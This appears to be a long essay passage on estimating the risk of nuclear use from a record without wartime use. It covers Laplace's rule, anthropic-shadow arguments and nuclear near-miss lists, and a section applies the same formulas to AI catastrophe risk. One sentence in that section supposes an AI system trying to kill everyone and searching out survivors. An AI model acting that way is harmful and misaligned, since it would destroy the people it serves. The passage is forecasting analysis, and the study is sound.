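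Some forecasts define use more narrowly. In a 2022 tournament with 169 forecasters, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people in a single event. A nuclear warning shot over empty sea would end the period of non-use but would not meet that threshold.

### Estimating a risk from zero events

The best-known method is Laplace's rule of succession. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown probability p of nuclear use. Before looking at any evidence, it takes every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Statisticians call a starting assumption of this kind a prior. After s events in n years, the average value of p is

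(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the yearly risk by adding one to the number of events and two to the number of years. With no wartime use in 81 years, the estimate is 1/83, or about 1.2% a year. The additions have the same effect as including two imaginary years in the record, one with nuclear use and one without.

The Jeffreys prior, which Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, uses for probabilities about which nothing is known, puts more weight on values of p near 0 and 1. It amounts to adding half an event in one imaginary year:

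(s + 0.5) / (n + 1)

This gives 0.5/82, or 0.6% a year, half the first estimate from exactly the same evidence.

It is also possible to do without a prior and ask how high the risk could have been before 81 quiet years became surprising. The 95% upper bound is the hazard at which so clean a record had only a 5% chance:

1 − 0.05^(1/81) ≈ 3.6%

When an operation has not yet harmed anyone, doctors use the rule of three to put an upper bound on its risk. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons that this bound is about 3/n, where n is the number of operations and is more than 30. For 81 years without wartime use of nuclear weapons, the rule gives an upper bound of 3.7% a year. Some forecasters in the tournament used the rule, but treating its result as a best estimate overstates the risk, because the result is close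 to the worst case. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson propose 2/(5n) as a best estimate, which gives 0.5% a year. They chose this formula to keep the largest expected error as small as possible.

All of these figures rise if 1945 counts.

| Method | 0 years with use in 81 | 1 year with use in 82 |
|---|---|---|
| Quigley and colleagues | 0.5% | 1.2% |
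| Jeffreys prior | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Rule of succession | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 95% upper bound | 3.6% | 5.7% |

The second column treats Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one event because the same government bombed both within three days. Some of the tournament's forecasters counted no relevant events in 77 years, some counted one, and some counted two. One team remarked that such choices could change an estimate "by an order of magnitude, or even more."

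Forecasters have good reason to leave 1945 out of the base rate. No other state had the bomb, so nobody could retaliate with one, and few people knew what it would do to a city. But some forecasters left 1945 out because it happened during a world war. Their estimate is therefore of the risk in the absence of a world war, and they still need to add the chance that one breaks out and turns nuclear.

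Compounding 1.2% a year overstates the risk over longer periods because the true annual risk is uncertain. Compounding gives 70% for a century, while the rule of succession gives T / (82 + T) for the next T years, or 55% for a century. The Jeffreys prior gives 33% for a century.

### How little the record decides

The table shows how likely 81 years without wartime use would have been at different levels of annual risk, assuming the risk had been constant since 1945.

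| Annual hazard | Chance of 81 years without use | Chance of use in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 3% | 8.5% | 95% |
| 10% | 0.02% | almost 100% |

Eighty-one years without wartime use make an annual hazard of 10% close to impossible and one of 3% doubtful, but they barely distinguish between lower hazards. The chance of such a record is 92% if the hazard is 0.1% a year and 44% if it is 1%, although the first hazard makes nuclear use in the coming century improbable and the second makes it more likely than not. Even a hazard of zero would make the record only 2.3 times as likely as a hazard of 1% would.

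Someone who began with even odds between 0.1% and 1% should now give the lower figure a probability of 68%. Someone who began 90% sure of the higher figure should still be 81% sure of it. For the record to favour 0.1% over 1% by 20 to 1, non-use would have to last 331 years, another 250 from now. (All this takes the record at face value, which people who might not have survived a nuclear war may not be entitled to do.)

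Eighty-one years without wartime use do count against very high estimates of the risk. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras 2019) describes a 2005 survey for the American senator Richard Lugar, in which 79 respondents estimated the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. Their answers ranged from 0 to 100%. If the chance had been 50% in every decade since 1945, there would have been only a 0.4% chance of no attack by now. However, a respondent who gave a high estimate out of fear of terrorists could fairly reply that the danger was new.

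People who think nuclear weapons keep the peace often cite how long it has lasted. In 2009 the political scientist Kenneth Waltz called 64 years without a war among nuclear states "against all historical precedent". Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, replied in the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *How confident should a nuclear optimist be* that statistics did not justify projecting those 64 years more than 21 years ahead with 95% confidence, or more than 14 years with 99%. He compared Waltz's reasoning to that of NASA managers who, before the loss of the Challenger, took about two dozen successful shuttle launches as proof of safety. By the rule of succession, 24 successes still leave a 4% chance of failure on the next launch.

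Hellman's conclusion is right, but his figures are easy to misread. They match 64 divided by 3.0 and by 4.6, which are the average waits, in years, at the highest hazards consistent with the record. When the average wait is 21 years, the chance of nuclear use within 21 years is 63%, so no one can be 95% confident that 21 years will pass without it. The same calculation for 81 years gives average waits of 27 and 18 years.

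### Counting something other than years

A year with no crisis offers few chances for a nuclear war, so it may be better to count crises than years. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn 2026) lists four occasions when states may have moved closer to nuclear war: Berlin in 1961, Cuba in 1962, Ukraine in 2022, and India and Pakistan in 2025. None led to nuclear use. For the next such crisis, the rule of succession gives a risk of 1/6, or 17%, and the Jeffreys prior gives 10%. The risk in an ordinary crisis would be lower, since Bunn picked these four as examples of danger.

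Surviving a crisis shows very little about how dangerous it was. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy thought the chance of the Soviets going to war was between 1 in 3 and 1 in 2. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later put it at up to 1 in 100. A peaceful ending was at least 99% likely by Bundy's estimate and about 67% likely by the lower of Kennedy's, so the peaceful outcome was only about 1.5 times as likely if Bundy was right.

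The list of wars that nuclear states fought against states without the bomb is longer. It includes Korea, Vietnam, China's invasion of Vietnam in 1979, the Soviet and American wars in Afghanistan, the Falklands, the Gulf War, Iraq, Ukraine and the 2026 war on Iran. None of these ten wars involved nuclear use, so the rule of succession gives an 8% chance (1/12) of use in the next one. If the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki is counted at all, it belongs in this class rather than among crises between nuclear states, because the United States was the only nuclear state at the time. Including it raises the estimate to 15% (2/13).

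Exposure can also be measured by counting the years that pairs of rival states have both had nuclear weapons. Nine nuclear states make 36 possible pairs, but some, such as Britain and France, are very unlikely to attack each other. A more sensible list has six pairs: the United States with Russia, China and North Korea; China with Russia and India; and India with Pakistan. Counting each pair from the date by which both states had tested a weapon gives 303 pair-years.

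The next table applies the rule of succession to each exposure and converts the result into an annual risk.

| Exposure | Amount with no use | Risk per unit | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 81 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Bunn's crises | 4 | 17% | 0.8% at the average pace since 1945 |
| Wars against states without the bomb | 10 | 8.3% | 1.0% at the average pace since 1945 |
| Years for each of six rival pairs | 303 | 0.33% | 2.0% with all six pairs |
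| Years for every pair of nuclear states | 1,582 | 0.06% | 2.2% with all 36 pairs |

The annual risks calculated from years, crises and wars are close because, when no event has occurred, the rule of succession in effect spreads one imaginary event over all the exposure so far, whatever the unit. Switching units changes the annual risk only if the current yearly exposure differs from the average since 1945. There are more nuclear rivalries now than in an average year since then, so counting pairs of rivals gives a higher risk.

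Recent crises have a larger effect. Two of Bunn's four crises fell in the five years from 2022 to 2026. If crises like these continue at that pace, the annual risk is 6.7%, more than five times the estimate from years alone. Two crises are too few to establish a new pace, and starting the count in the year of a crisis exaggerates it. Still, crises are probably a better measure of exposure than years for a forecaster who knows that one is under way, because counting by years gives October 1962 the same risk as a quiet month.

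### If the risk changes from year to year

No one thinks the hazard was constant. Suppose the risk was one in three in 1962, as Kennedy's lower figure implies, and 0.1% in every other year. The chance of 81 years without use would then have been 62%, so this uneven history fits the record better than a steady 1%. Its average hazard is about 0.5% a year, though no single year had that hazard. A forecaster who accepts this history should expect very little danger in most years and a great deal in a few, and should spend most effort on estimating how often years as dangerous as 1962 will occur.

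Dividing the record into periods creates a different problem, because a shorter record without use gives a higher estimate of risk. If the end of the Cold War changed the risk so much that earlier years no longer count, the relevant record is the 37 years from 1990 to 2026. The rule of succession then gives 2.6% a year, with an upper bound of 7.8%. Both figures are higher than those for the whole record, although many people think the world became safer after 1989. Lundgren assumes that the risk of a general war among the great powers dropped to zero after the Cold War. The formula does not take into account why a period began.

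Years without nuclear use do not necessarily lower the estimated annual risk. *Which way should we update about uncertain events over time*, a LessWrong discussion, mentions three ways to model the problem: Laplace's rule, a rate that follows an underlying trend, and a "hope function", which suits events that can happen only within a limited time. As an example of the third, if a forecaster gives a 50% chance that nuclear weapons will be used in the 162 years after 1945, with each year equally likely, the annual risk starts at 0.31%. After 81 years without use, the chance that it is still coming has fallen to 33%, but only 81 years remain in which it could happen, so the annual risk has risen to 0.41%. The 162-year deadline is arbitrary, and the example shows only that whether the estimated risk rises or falls depends on the model.

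### Deterrence, taboo and luck

To choose a model, a forecaster needs some idea of why nobody has used the bomb since 1945. The historian Gavin (2020) writes in *How Dangerous?* that nobody really knows why there has never been a thermonuclear war, and that historians still disagree about what caused a war that did happen, the First World War. Several prominent strategists, however, have told him that they already know all they need to about how deterrence works.

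Waltz attributes the absence of wartime use to deterrence. He argues that very few political goals are worth a nuclear war, so states press their claims up to a point and then back off. Hellman quotes Colin Powell, the former American secretary of state, as saying that states understand that "you cannot use these weapons without inviting suicidal response". On this view, the risk is low and should stay low as long as both sides can retaliate. Waltz even welcomed the spread of nuclear weapons, though few other strategists did.

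The economist Thomas Schelling argued that in a crisis neither side needs to threaten deliberate suicide, because both know that events may get out of hand, and this shared danger makes them cautious. If he was right, deterrence depends on a real risk, and we should expect long quiet periods and a substantial chance of disaster in each serious crisis, much like the history with one terrible year.

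Deterrence is a weaker explanation for why nuclear weapons weren't used in the ten listed wars, because the enemy had no bomb to retaliate with. The enemy's allies sometimes had one, as in Korea and Vietnam, but Argentina had no nuclear ally in 1982. Bunn lists an attack on a state with neither a bomb nor a nuclear ally as one case in which a leader might expect to gain from using nuclear weapons.

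The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes this restraint to a taboo. She argues that leaders came to regard nuclear use as morally illegitimate, and that this kept the United States from using nuclear weapons in Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf War. Woolf (2026), in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*, traces the norm to the 1950s and 1960s, when atmospheric tests and memories of Hiroshima persuaded people that these weapons were unlike any others. If the taboo has grown stronger with time, the risk today is lower than the average since 1945. But Scouras cites Tannenwald's later work for the view that the taboo is increasingly fragile.

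Recent evidence about the taboo against nuclear use is mixed. In November 2026, an American magazine illustrated what a US nuclear strike on an Iranian mountain might look like, as though this were an ordinary military option. *¿Hacia una nueva era nuclear?* (Cabello, 2026) reports that the American, Chinese and Russian leaders again rejected nuclear war that month, the kind of statement Woolf had recommended in July. Such statements are easy to make, though, and we can infer little from either example about what a leader would do when losing a war.

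If a taboo explains why nuclear weapons have not been used in war since 1945, the next use would also affect every later forecast. Scouras points out that no body of research supports the common presumption that the taboo would collapse once someone broke it, and that a limited use might even strengthen it. All the estimates from zero events therefore apply only to the first use since 1945, not to how many would follow.

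Benoît Pelopidas, the critic of proliferation forecasts, attributes more of the non-use to luck. He argues that some crises ended without nuclear use for reasons that nobody controlled, and that scholars who overlook this become too confident that leaders can manage the next one. He relies more on the details of near misses than on the length of the record. If luck explains much of the non-use, the risk was higher than the record suggests, and it will remain high until states change how they handle their weapons. After a warning of attack, the American or Russian president would have only four to eight minutes to decide whether to launch the weapons on high alert (Evans 2026, *The threat of nuclear weapons is greater than ever*).

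Luck could explain the 81 years without wartime use. If the risk of use were a constant 1% per year, the chance of such a long period without it would be about 44%. At 3% per year, the chance would be about 8%.

Lundgren tried to measure how much deterrence had contributed. Using a data set by the political scientist Jack Levy, he counted nine general wars among the great powers between 1495 and 1945, which implies a 2.6% chance of a general war starting in any year that began without one. At that rate, the chance of no such war in the 81 years since 1945 would be 12%. But the rate ranged from 0.8% to 6.0% across periods of about 150 years, which would put the chance anywhere from 52% to 0.7%, so whether the long peace is "against all historical precedent" depends on which period is used for comparison.

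Lundgren then started from a Jeffreys prior, with an average of 50%, for the share of general wars that nuclear weapons prevent. After 66 years without a general war, the average had risen to 65%, with a 95% interval from 0.5% to 99.94%. The evidence barely narrowed his initial range. He attributed the whole absence of war to nuclear weapons, so even this modest rise is probably too large.

Deterrence, the nuclear taboo and luck can each explain part of why nuclear weapons have not been used in war since 1945. Deterrence probably matters most in crises between nuclear states, and the taboo in wars against states without nuclear weapons, while luck explains why failures of control did not lead to use. It would take centuries more without wartime use to distinguish these explanations, but documents that show what leaders considered, and why they decided against it, can do so much sooner.

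### The same formulas applied to AI

People sometimes also argue that the risk from AI is low because it has not yet caused a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of humanity, the threshold the Forecasting Research Institute used for nuclear weapons. Powerful AI has been in wide use for about four years, counting from the release of ChatGPT, and has caused nothing close to that.

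The rule of succession gives a risk of 1/6, or 17%, for the next year. The Jeffreys prior gives 10%, and the 95% upper bound is 53%. The rule of three would give 75%, but it does not work with so few observations.

None of these figures is a sensible estimate of the danger from AI. With no data, the rule of succession gives (0 + 1) / (0 + 2), a 50% chance of catastrophe in the first year. Rob Wiblin makes fun of people who give any unprecedented event a 50/50 chance, and points out that they contradict themselves when asked about periods of different lengths. If each half of a century has an independent 50% chance of a catastrophe, the whole century has a 75% chance. The rule of succession avoids this contradiction only by fixing a unit of time, here the year, and giving even odds to the first one. That choice hardly affects the estimate after 81 years, but it determines most of the estimate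 after four.

A more general version of the rule shows this. The forecaster starts from one imaginary catastrophe in m years, where m can be any number. After n quiet years, the estimated chance of a catastrophe in the next year is 1 / (m + n). Setting m to 2 gives the rule of succession.

| Starting estimate of annual risk | After 4 quiet years (AI) | After 81 quiet years (nuclear weapons) |
|---|---|---|
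| 1 in 2 | 17% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 10 | 7.1% | 1.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.96% | 0.55% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.09% |

After eighty-one years without wartime nuclear use, people who initially put the annual risk at 50% and at 10% would almost agree. After four years without an AI catastrophe, their estimates of that risk would still be far apart, and someone who started at 1% or below would have learned almost nothing. Four such years had a 99.6% chance of occurring if the annual risk was 0.1% and a 96% chance if it was 1%, so they favour the lower figure by only 1.04 to 1. A forecaster who says that the annual risk from AI is 0.1% "because nothing has happened yet" must have believed something close to that in 2022.

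The tournament fits this pattern. It ended in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, and its forecasters disagreed more about AI than about nuclear weapons.

Exposure is also growing, so four years without an AI catastrophe are weaker evidence of safety than they sound. If the opportunities for a catastrophe double every year as more people give AI systems more to do, and the first year counts as one unit, the first four years total 15 units and the fifth adds 16. Applied to those units in small steps, the rule of succession gives a 52% chance of catastrophe in the fifth year instead of 17%. Neither percentage is credible, but the comparison of exposure is sound. Under the doubling assumption, next year would contain more exposure than the entire record so far, and much of it would come from systems more capable than any in that record.

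## Whether survivors can trust their own record

A nuclear war that killed everyone would have left nobody to count the years since 1945. This creates an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because some outcomes would have left nobody to record them. Some people conclude that a clean record says nothing about how dangerous the past was. Their argument runs as follows:

- A catastrophe that kills all observers cannot appear in any observer's past.
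- Everyone who looks back will therefore find no such catastrophe, whether the risk was high or low.
- An observation that is certain either way is no evidence for either.
- So the fact that humanity is still here is no evidence that the risk of extinction was low.

*We live in the luckiest timeline*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the world would look the same whether humanity had been "1-in-a-hundred lucky or 1-in-a-trillion lucky" during the Cold War.

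### The anthropic shadow

The standard version of the argument comes from Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*. Let P be the chance that a catastrophe, such as the eruption of a supervolcano, happened in some past period, and let Q be the chance that humanity survives one. The chance that survivors have a catastrophe in their past is then

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Ćirković and colleagues give an example in which the probability of a volcanic eruption (P) is 50% and the probability that people survive it (Q) is 10%. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. The volcano erupts on 500 of them, and people survive on 50 of those 500. That leaves 550 planets with people, and the inhabitants find traces of an eruption on only 50 of them, or 9%. The true risk was 5.5 times as high. As Q approaches zero, the ratio of the true risk to the observed rate grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues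 conclude that people "should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly wipe out humanity.

"Anthropic Shadow" lists nuclear war and AI among the threats to human survival, but it is mainly about asteroids, eruptions and exploding stars, whose rates scientists estimate from geological records. Others have extended its argument to the few decades of nuclear history.

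### How many people a nuclear war would leave

The argument is strongest when a catastrophe leaves no survivors, and few estimates of nuclear war have everyone dying. A commenter on the LessWrong post thinks no nuclear incident in the Cold War would have killed more than 25% of humanity. *"We've been fine before, so we'll be fine again" is a fallacy* puts typical estimates for an all-out war at around 70%. *Nuclear Fine-Tuning*, an essay by a philosophy undergraduate, assumes 95%. Even a war that killed 70% of today's population would leave more than two billion people who knew it had happened.

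*Nuclear Fine-Tuning* gives a formula for such partial cases. Imagine many worlds like this one. If a nuclear war has happened in a fraction X of them, and each of those worlds now has a fraction s of the population it would otherwise have had, the share of all people with a war in their past is

sX / (sX + 1 − X)

Suppose the annual risk of such a war has been 1% since 1945. After 81 years, 56% of worlds would have had one. If each war left 30% of the population alive, 27% of people would have a war in their past, and the other 73% would see a clean record. At an annual risk of 0.1%, 98% of people would see a clean record. A clean record would therefore still favour the lower risk, but only by 1.3 to 1, compared with 2.1 to 1 without the selection effect.

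| Population left after a war | People with a clean record, 1% annual risk | People with a clean record, 0.1% annual risk | Odds in favour of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no selection effect) | 44% | 92% | 2.1 to 1 |
| 75% | 51% | 94% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 30% | 73% | 98% | 1.3 to 1 |
| 5% | 94% | 99.6% | 1.06 to 1 |
| None | 100% | 100% | 1 to 1 |

These figures accept the selection argument in full, yet it removes only part of the evidence unless almost everyone dies. If a war would leave many survivors, the fact that we haven't had one is still evidence against a very high risk. *Nuclear Fine-Tuning* supposes a 95% chance of global nuclear catastrophe before 2020. If such a war left 30% of the population, then across the possible histories, 85% of people alive today would be living after one. *Nuclear war anthropics* makes the same point without numbers, arguing that if the near misses were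 as dangerous as people say, there should be many histories in which people are living in the ruins.

The essay that cites the 70% estimate also describes a simulation of 100,000 worlds, in which disasters killed anywhere from 2% of the population to everyone. For disasters that left survivors, the average inhabitant's history understated the true rate by surprisingly little. When the worst disasters also did lasting damage to population growth, average inhabitants estimated the rate of the most severe survivable disasters at about half its true value. The author suspects, for reasons outside the simulation, that the real effect is stronger.

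The bias should be smaller still for the record of non-use, because the use of a single small weapon could end that record and leave nearly everyone alive to report it. The selection effect could hide a high rate of nuclear use only if almost every first use led to a war that killed most of humanity.

### Why survival may still count as evidence

Humanity's survival of the Cold War is evidence that the Cold War was less dangerous, because a safe Cold War would have made survival more likely. In *Anthropics made easy?*, Stuart Armstrong reports that five of the seven people he asked about this at or around a conference on effective altruism got it wrong. He thinks people confuse two probabilities. Given that people are here discussing the Cold War, the chance that humanity survived it is 100%, however dangerous it was. But the relevant probability is the chance that the Cold War was safe,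 given that humanity survived.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas gives the fullest reply to the anthropic shadow argument in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He points out that survivors know both that humanity has lasted this long and how many eruptions it has been through. The 5.5 calculation leaves out the first fact.

A small example in Thomas's model shows how much this matters. Suppose people have lived through 11 periods and seen one eruption, and any eruption has a 10% chance of leaving survivors. They want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11.

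| Evidence | Risk it favours | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity survived all 11 periods | 1 in 11 | 280 to 1 |
| Given survival, there was exactly one eruption | 1 in 2 | 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 1 in 11 | 72 to 1 |

Survivors of a volcano with a risk of 1 in 2 would expect to find about one eruption in 11 periods, which is where the 5.5 comes from. But hardly anyone survives 11 periods with such a volcano. Once people take their survival into account, their best estimate is the frequency they observed. Thomas compares ignoring survival to base-rate neglect, the mistake of judging a medical test result without considering how common the disease is.

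He also explains why the opposite view is so tempting. Someone who catches only big fish in a net with six-inch holes has learned nothing about small ones, and people assume that survivors looking at their own past are in the same position. The analogy fails because the risk of extinction strongly affects whether anyone is alive to look, while the size of the holes is usually unrelated to which fish are in the pond.

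### The disputed step

Thomas's reply assumes that people may count their survival as evidence even though they could not have observed the alternative. To defend this, he imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. Jill could have watched humanity die out, so its survival should lower her estimate of the rate of volcanic eruptions. Jack can know everything Jill knows about Earth's history, and the only thing he knows that she doesn't is "I am Jack". Thomas sees no way for that to affect the estimate, so Jack should lower his too.

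A critic could accept this and still object to what Thomas says about Jill. Normally, someone who knows that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads should be 50% confident of heads. Thomas applies this rule to people who know who they are, even when the coin determines how many people will ever exist, and concedes that this is "bound to be one of the points of controversy". Philosophers disagree about such cases because a person who did not yet know who they were might learn something about the coin by finding out.

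Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they had been picked at random from everyone who exists. The competing self-indication assumption also gives extra weight to hypotheses on which more people exist. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* applies both to a Cold War that carried either a 99% or a 10% risk of extinction, each equally likely at the outset. A billion people live before it, and another billion live after it if humanity survives. When there is only one world, both theories give odds of 90 to 1 in favour of the lower risk, the same as ordinary reasoning from the chances of survival (90% divided by 1%).

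The selection effect can return if there are many worlds and all of them have the same risk. At a 99% risk, about 1% of all people live after the Cold War, compared with 47% at a 10% risk. By the self-sampling assumption, people living after it should therefore favour the lower risk by 48 to 1. This evidence disappears completely only if they compare themselves only with others who live after the Cold War. *Nuclear Fine-Tuning* does something close to this by assuming many worlds and counting only people alive in the 2020s, and the table of nuclear survivors above relies on the same choice. That choice is hard to justify because it leaves out the people whose deaths would have shown that the risk was high.

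Thomas has the better argument, though survival is often weak evidence. *Datasets that change the odds you exist* (Dynomight, 2024) illustrates this with two boxes of revolvers. In one box, half the guns are fully loaded and half are empty, so anyone who picks a gun, fires it at their own head and lives knows that it is empty. In the other, every gun has bullets in three of its six chambers, so a survivor learns nothing new about the gun. The results would be the same if the person fired into the ground, so how much they learn depends on how unsure they were about the gun to begin with, not on the danger of death.

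Dynomight starts with an average estimate of a 1% chance of nuclear war per year and updates it on the 62 years without one after the Cuban missile crisis. The estimate falls to 0.64% if it was very uncertain to begin with, but only to 0.986% if it was held with confidence.

### Near misses as a way round the problem

People who accept the selection argument need evidence that does not depend on humanity's survival. For asteroids, they could in theory count craters on the Moon, though Ćirković and colleagues say scientists can't yet date enough of them. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom used the age of the Earth to estimate an upper limit on the rate of cosmic disasters that destroy planets. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier than Earth.

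Forecasters can't check the rate of nuclear war on other planets, but they may be able to use near misses instead, because these leave people alive to report them. They can count the near misses and multiply by the chance that each one would have ended in war. *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses* estimates that chance from studies of industrial accidents, one of which found 50 to 100 near misses for every accident, while others found 300, 600 or 3,000. Assuming 100 near misses for every catastrophe and about one near miss a year from all global dangers combined, it predicts a global catastrophe within 50 to 100 years.

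A commenter showed how much the result depends on the assumptions. Assuming 63 years of cold war per century, the chance of nuclear winter per century is 63% with one near miss in each of those years and a ratio of 100 to 1. It falls to 0.21% with one near miss every ten years and a ratio of 3,000 to 1.

Survivors can rely on their count of near misses if each incident was unlikely to cause extinction. Suppose dangerous incidents happen at a steady rate and 1% of them kill everyone. Survivors then see 99% of the true rate. If half of the incidents killed everyone, survivors would see only half the true rate.

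The chance of war per near miss is harder to estimate. To avoid the selection problem, the estimate has to come from evidence other than survival, such as a study of which safeguards failed and how likely the remaining ones were to hold. Inferring that each near miss was fairly safe because none led to war relies on survival again. This is legitimate by Thomas's argument, but anyone who rejects that argument still faces the selection problem. Industrial ratios avoid the problem, but factories may be a poor guide to missile crews.

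Without that chance, people can draw opposite conclusions from the same list of near misses. *How good is humanity at coordination?* describes one camp that sees the near misses as proof that people can't be trusted with extremely dangerous technology, and another that sees the lack of any nuclear use since 1945 as proof that they can. According to the post, the second camp tends to put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1–10%.

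### A catastrophe that leaves nobody

The selection effect would be stronger for an AI catastrophe that killed everyone than for a nuclear war, because no one would be left to look back on it. The bottom row of the survivor table would apply, and according to the selection argument, a clean record of any length would be no evidence about the risk. A nuclear war would probably spare many people far from the targets, and it would end when the weapons ran out. An AI system that was trying to kill everyone could keep looking for survivors.

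AI catastrophes that left survivors would still be in the record. One that killed just over 10% of humanity would leave nearly 90% alive. A record of 81 years without such a catastrophe would favour an annual risk of 0.1% over one of 1% by 2.0 to 1, barely less than the 2.1 to 1 without any selection effect.

Thomas's reply applies even to catastrophes that nobody could survive. He compares that case to a coin that lands tails 1,000 times in a row, after which anyone should think that heads is very unlikely. But four years without an AI catastrophe are almost no evidence even if he is right, and none if the selection argument is right, so for now the dispute makes almost no difference to a forecast about AI.

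## What counts as a nuclear near miss, and how many there were

A near miss is an event that someone believes had a real chance of ending in a nuclear detonation but did not. One list of near misses since 1945 has 10 entries and another has 59. A French analyst who reviewed 49 candidates concluded that almost none had been close.

### Four kinds of event

The encyclopedia article *Nuclear close calls* counts any incident that might have led to at least one nuclear explosion, including both a leader's deliberate threat and the crash of a bomber carrying nuclear weapons. NTI's *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, a fact sheet from an American security group, mentions accidental, mistaken and unauthorised launches. Deliberate use in a crisis is a fourth possibility. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the British research institute Chatham House, describes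 most of the examples below.

| Kind of event | Example | What prevents a detonation |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm: a person or machine reports an attack that isn't happening | In 1979 a training tape makes American computers show a Soviet attack | Other sensors, and people who doubt the warning |
| Crisis: leaders consider using nuclear weapons | In 1973 Israel's defence minister asks to prepare a nuclear demonstration, and the prime minister refuses | The leaders' judgment |
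| Unauthorised act: someone with access to a weapon fires it without permission | In 1962 American pilots over Alaska carry nuclear missiles that they could fire themselves | Locks and discipline |
| Accident: a weapon falls, burns or breaks | In 1961 a bomber breaks up over North Carolina | The weapon's own safety devices |

Some events fit several rows. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, an American spy plane lost its way near the North Pole and flew into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters chased it, and two American fighters with nuclear missiles took off to escort it home. In theory only the president could authorise nuclear use, but each pilot flew alone and could fire by pushing a few buttons. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, later wrote to President Kennedy that his side could easily have taken the spy plane for a nuclear bomber.

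A rate that mixes all four kinds is hard to interpret because each has its own exposure. False alarms increase with the hours that warning systems run, and accidents increase with the number of weapons that people move and handle. Even crises may differ too much from one another to be counted together. According to *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), scholars tend to assume that all nuclear crises follow the same logic but disagree about what it is.

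### Why the lists differ

Lewis and colleagues looked for cases in which a state considered using nuclear weapons and nearly did so through misjudgment or misperception. They found 13 between 1962 and 2002. They left out weapons accidents. They also left out the Berlin crisis of 1961 because they think both sides escalated it knowingly, although Bunn's list of four dangerous crises includes it.

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, count near misses much more broadly. They define nuclear war as one state attacking another with nuclear weapons, describe 14 ways it could start, and include incidents that may have threatened to start such a war. One of their 60 entries is the actual war of 1945, which leaves 59 near misses. These include the Cuban missile crisis, an alarm set off by a bear at an American base, and cases involving terrorist groups,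 such as Al Qaeda, that never had a nuclear bomb.

Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents. Wildeford (2022), in *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down*, counted ten incidents, including only accidental ones that had a non-negligible chance of leading to a nuclear exchange if things had gone differently.

| List | Near misses or candidates | Average from August 1945 to publication |
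|---|---|---|
| Baum and colleagues | 59 | one every 15 months |
| Tertrais | 49 | one every 18 months |
| Lewis and colleagues | 13 | one every 5.3 years |
| Wildeford | 10 | one every 7.7 years |

The highest rate is about six times the lowest, partly because the sources differ on what counts as a single event. Lewis and colleagues have three entries for the Cuban missile crisis, while Wildeford counts the whole crisis once. *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani 2016) cuts the Chatham House total from 13 to 12 by merging two American false alarms. Merging the three Cuban entries as well would leave ten.

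Some of the 13 cases are also doubtful under the list's own rule. The British entry for October 1962 describes bombers and missiles on high alert, but nothing in it suggests that anyone in Britain nearly launched one. In the Israeli case of 1973, the prime minister refused even to let preparations begin.

### What "close" means

Someone who calls an event close is claiming that a small change would have led to a detonation. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so people have to guess. Future of Life Institute's *Nuclear Close Calls* quotes several people on which incident was the scariest. One of them, Janos Kramar, leaned toward a Russian false alarm in 1995 because it reached the president. He would have chosen a 1962 incident involving a Soviet submarine, with about a 25% chance of disaster, if he had thought that such incidents would lead to all-out war. Richard Mallah chose a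 Soviet false alarm in 1983 because the officer on duty remembered his decision as 50/50. That figure describes only the officer's decision, and other people would still have had to act before the Soviet Union launched a missile.

A more careful way to judge how close an incident came to a detonation is to list the barriers that remained and estimate the chance that each would fail once the earlier ones had failed. Multiplying these chances gives the chance of a detonation. With three barriers left, a 1 in 10 chance of failure at each gives 1 in 1,000, while a 1 in 2 chance gives 1 in 8. Historians can often establish what the barriers were, but the chances of failure are guesses. These chances may also rise together in a crisis, because everyone in the chain of command is more willing to believe in an attack.

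Baum and colleagues describe a near miss as an event that brings a state's inclination to use nuclear weapons close to the threshold at which it would use them. The inclination and the threshold are both uncertain, and Baum and colleagues decline to say how close any of their incidents came, because experts disagree.

### The submarine B-59

In October 1962 the Soviet Union sent four submarines with nuclear torpedoes toward Cuba. American ships dropped practice depth charges to force one of them, B-59, to surface. The United States had told the Soviet government that it would do this, but nobody told the submarine crews. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach the general staff and thought war might have begun. An officer later recalled him saying, "We're going to blast them now!"

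Accounts conflict about what happened next. In one version that Baum and colleagues report, Savitsky ordered his crew to ready the nuclear torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov, the second captain, narrowly prevented the launch by refusing to permit it. In another, Arkhipov helped calm Savitsky, but the submarine was never close to firing.

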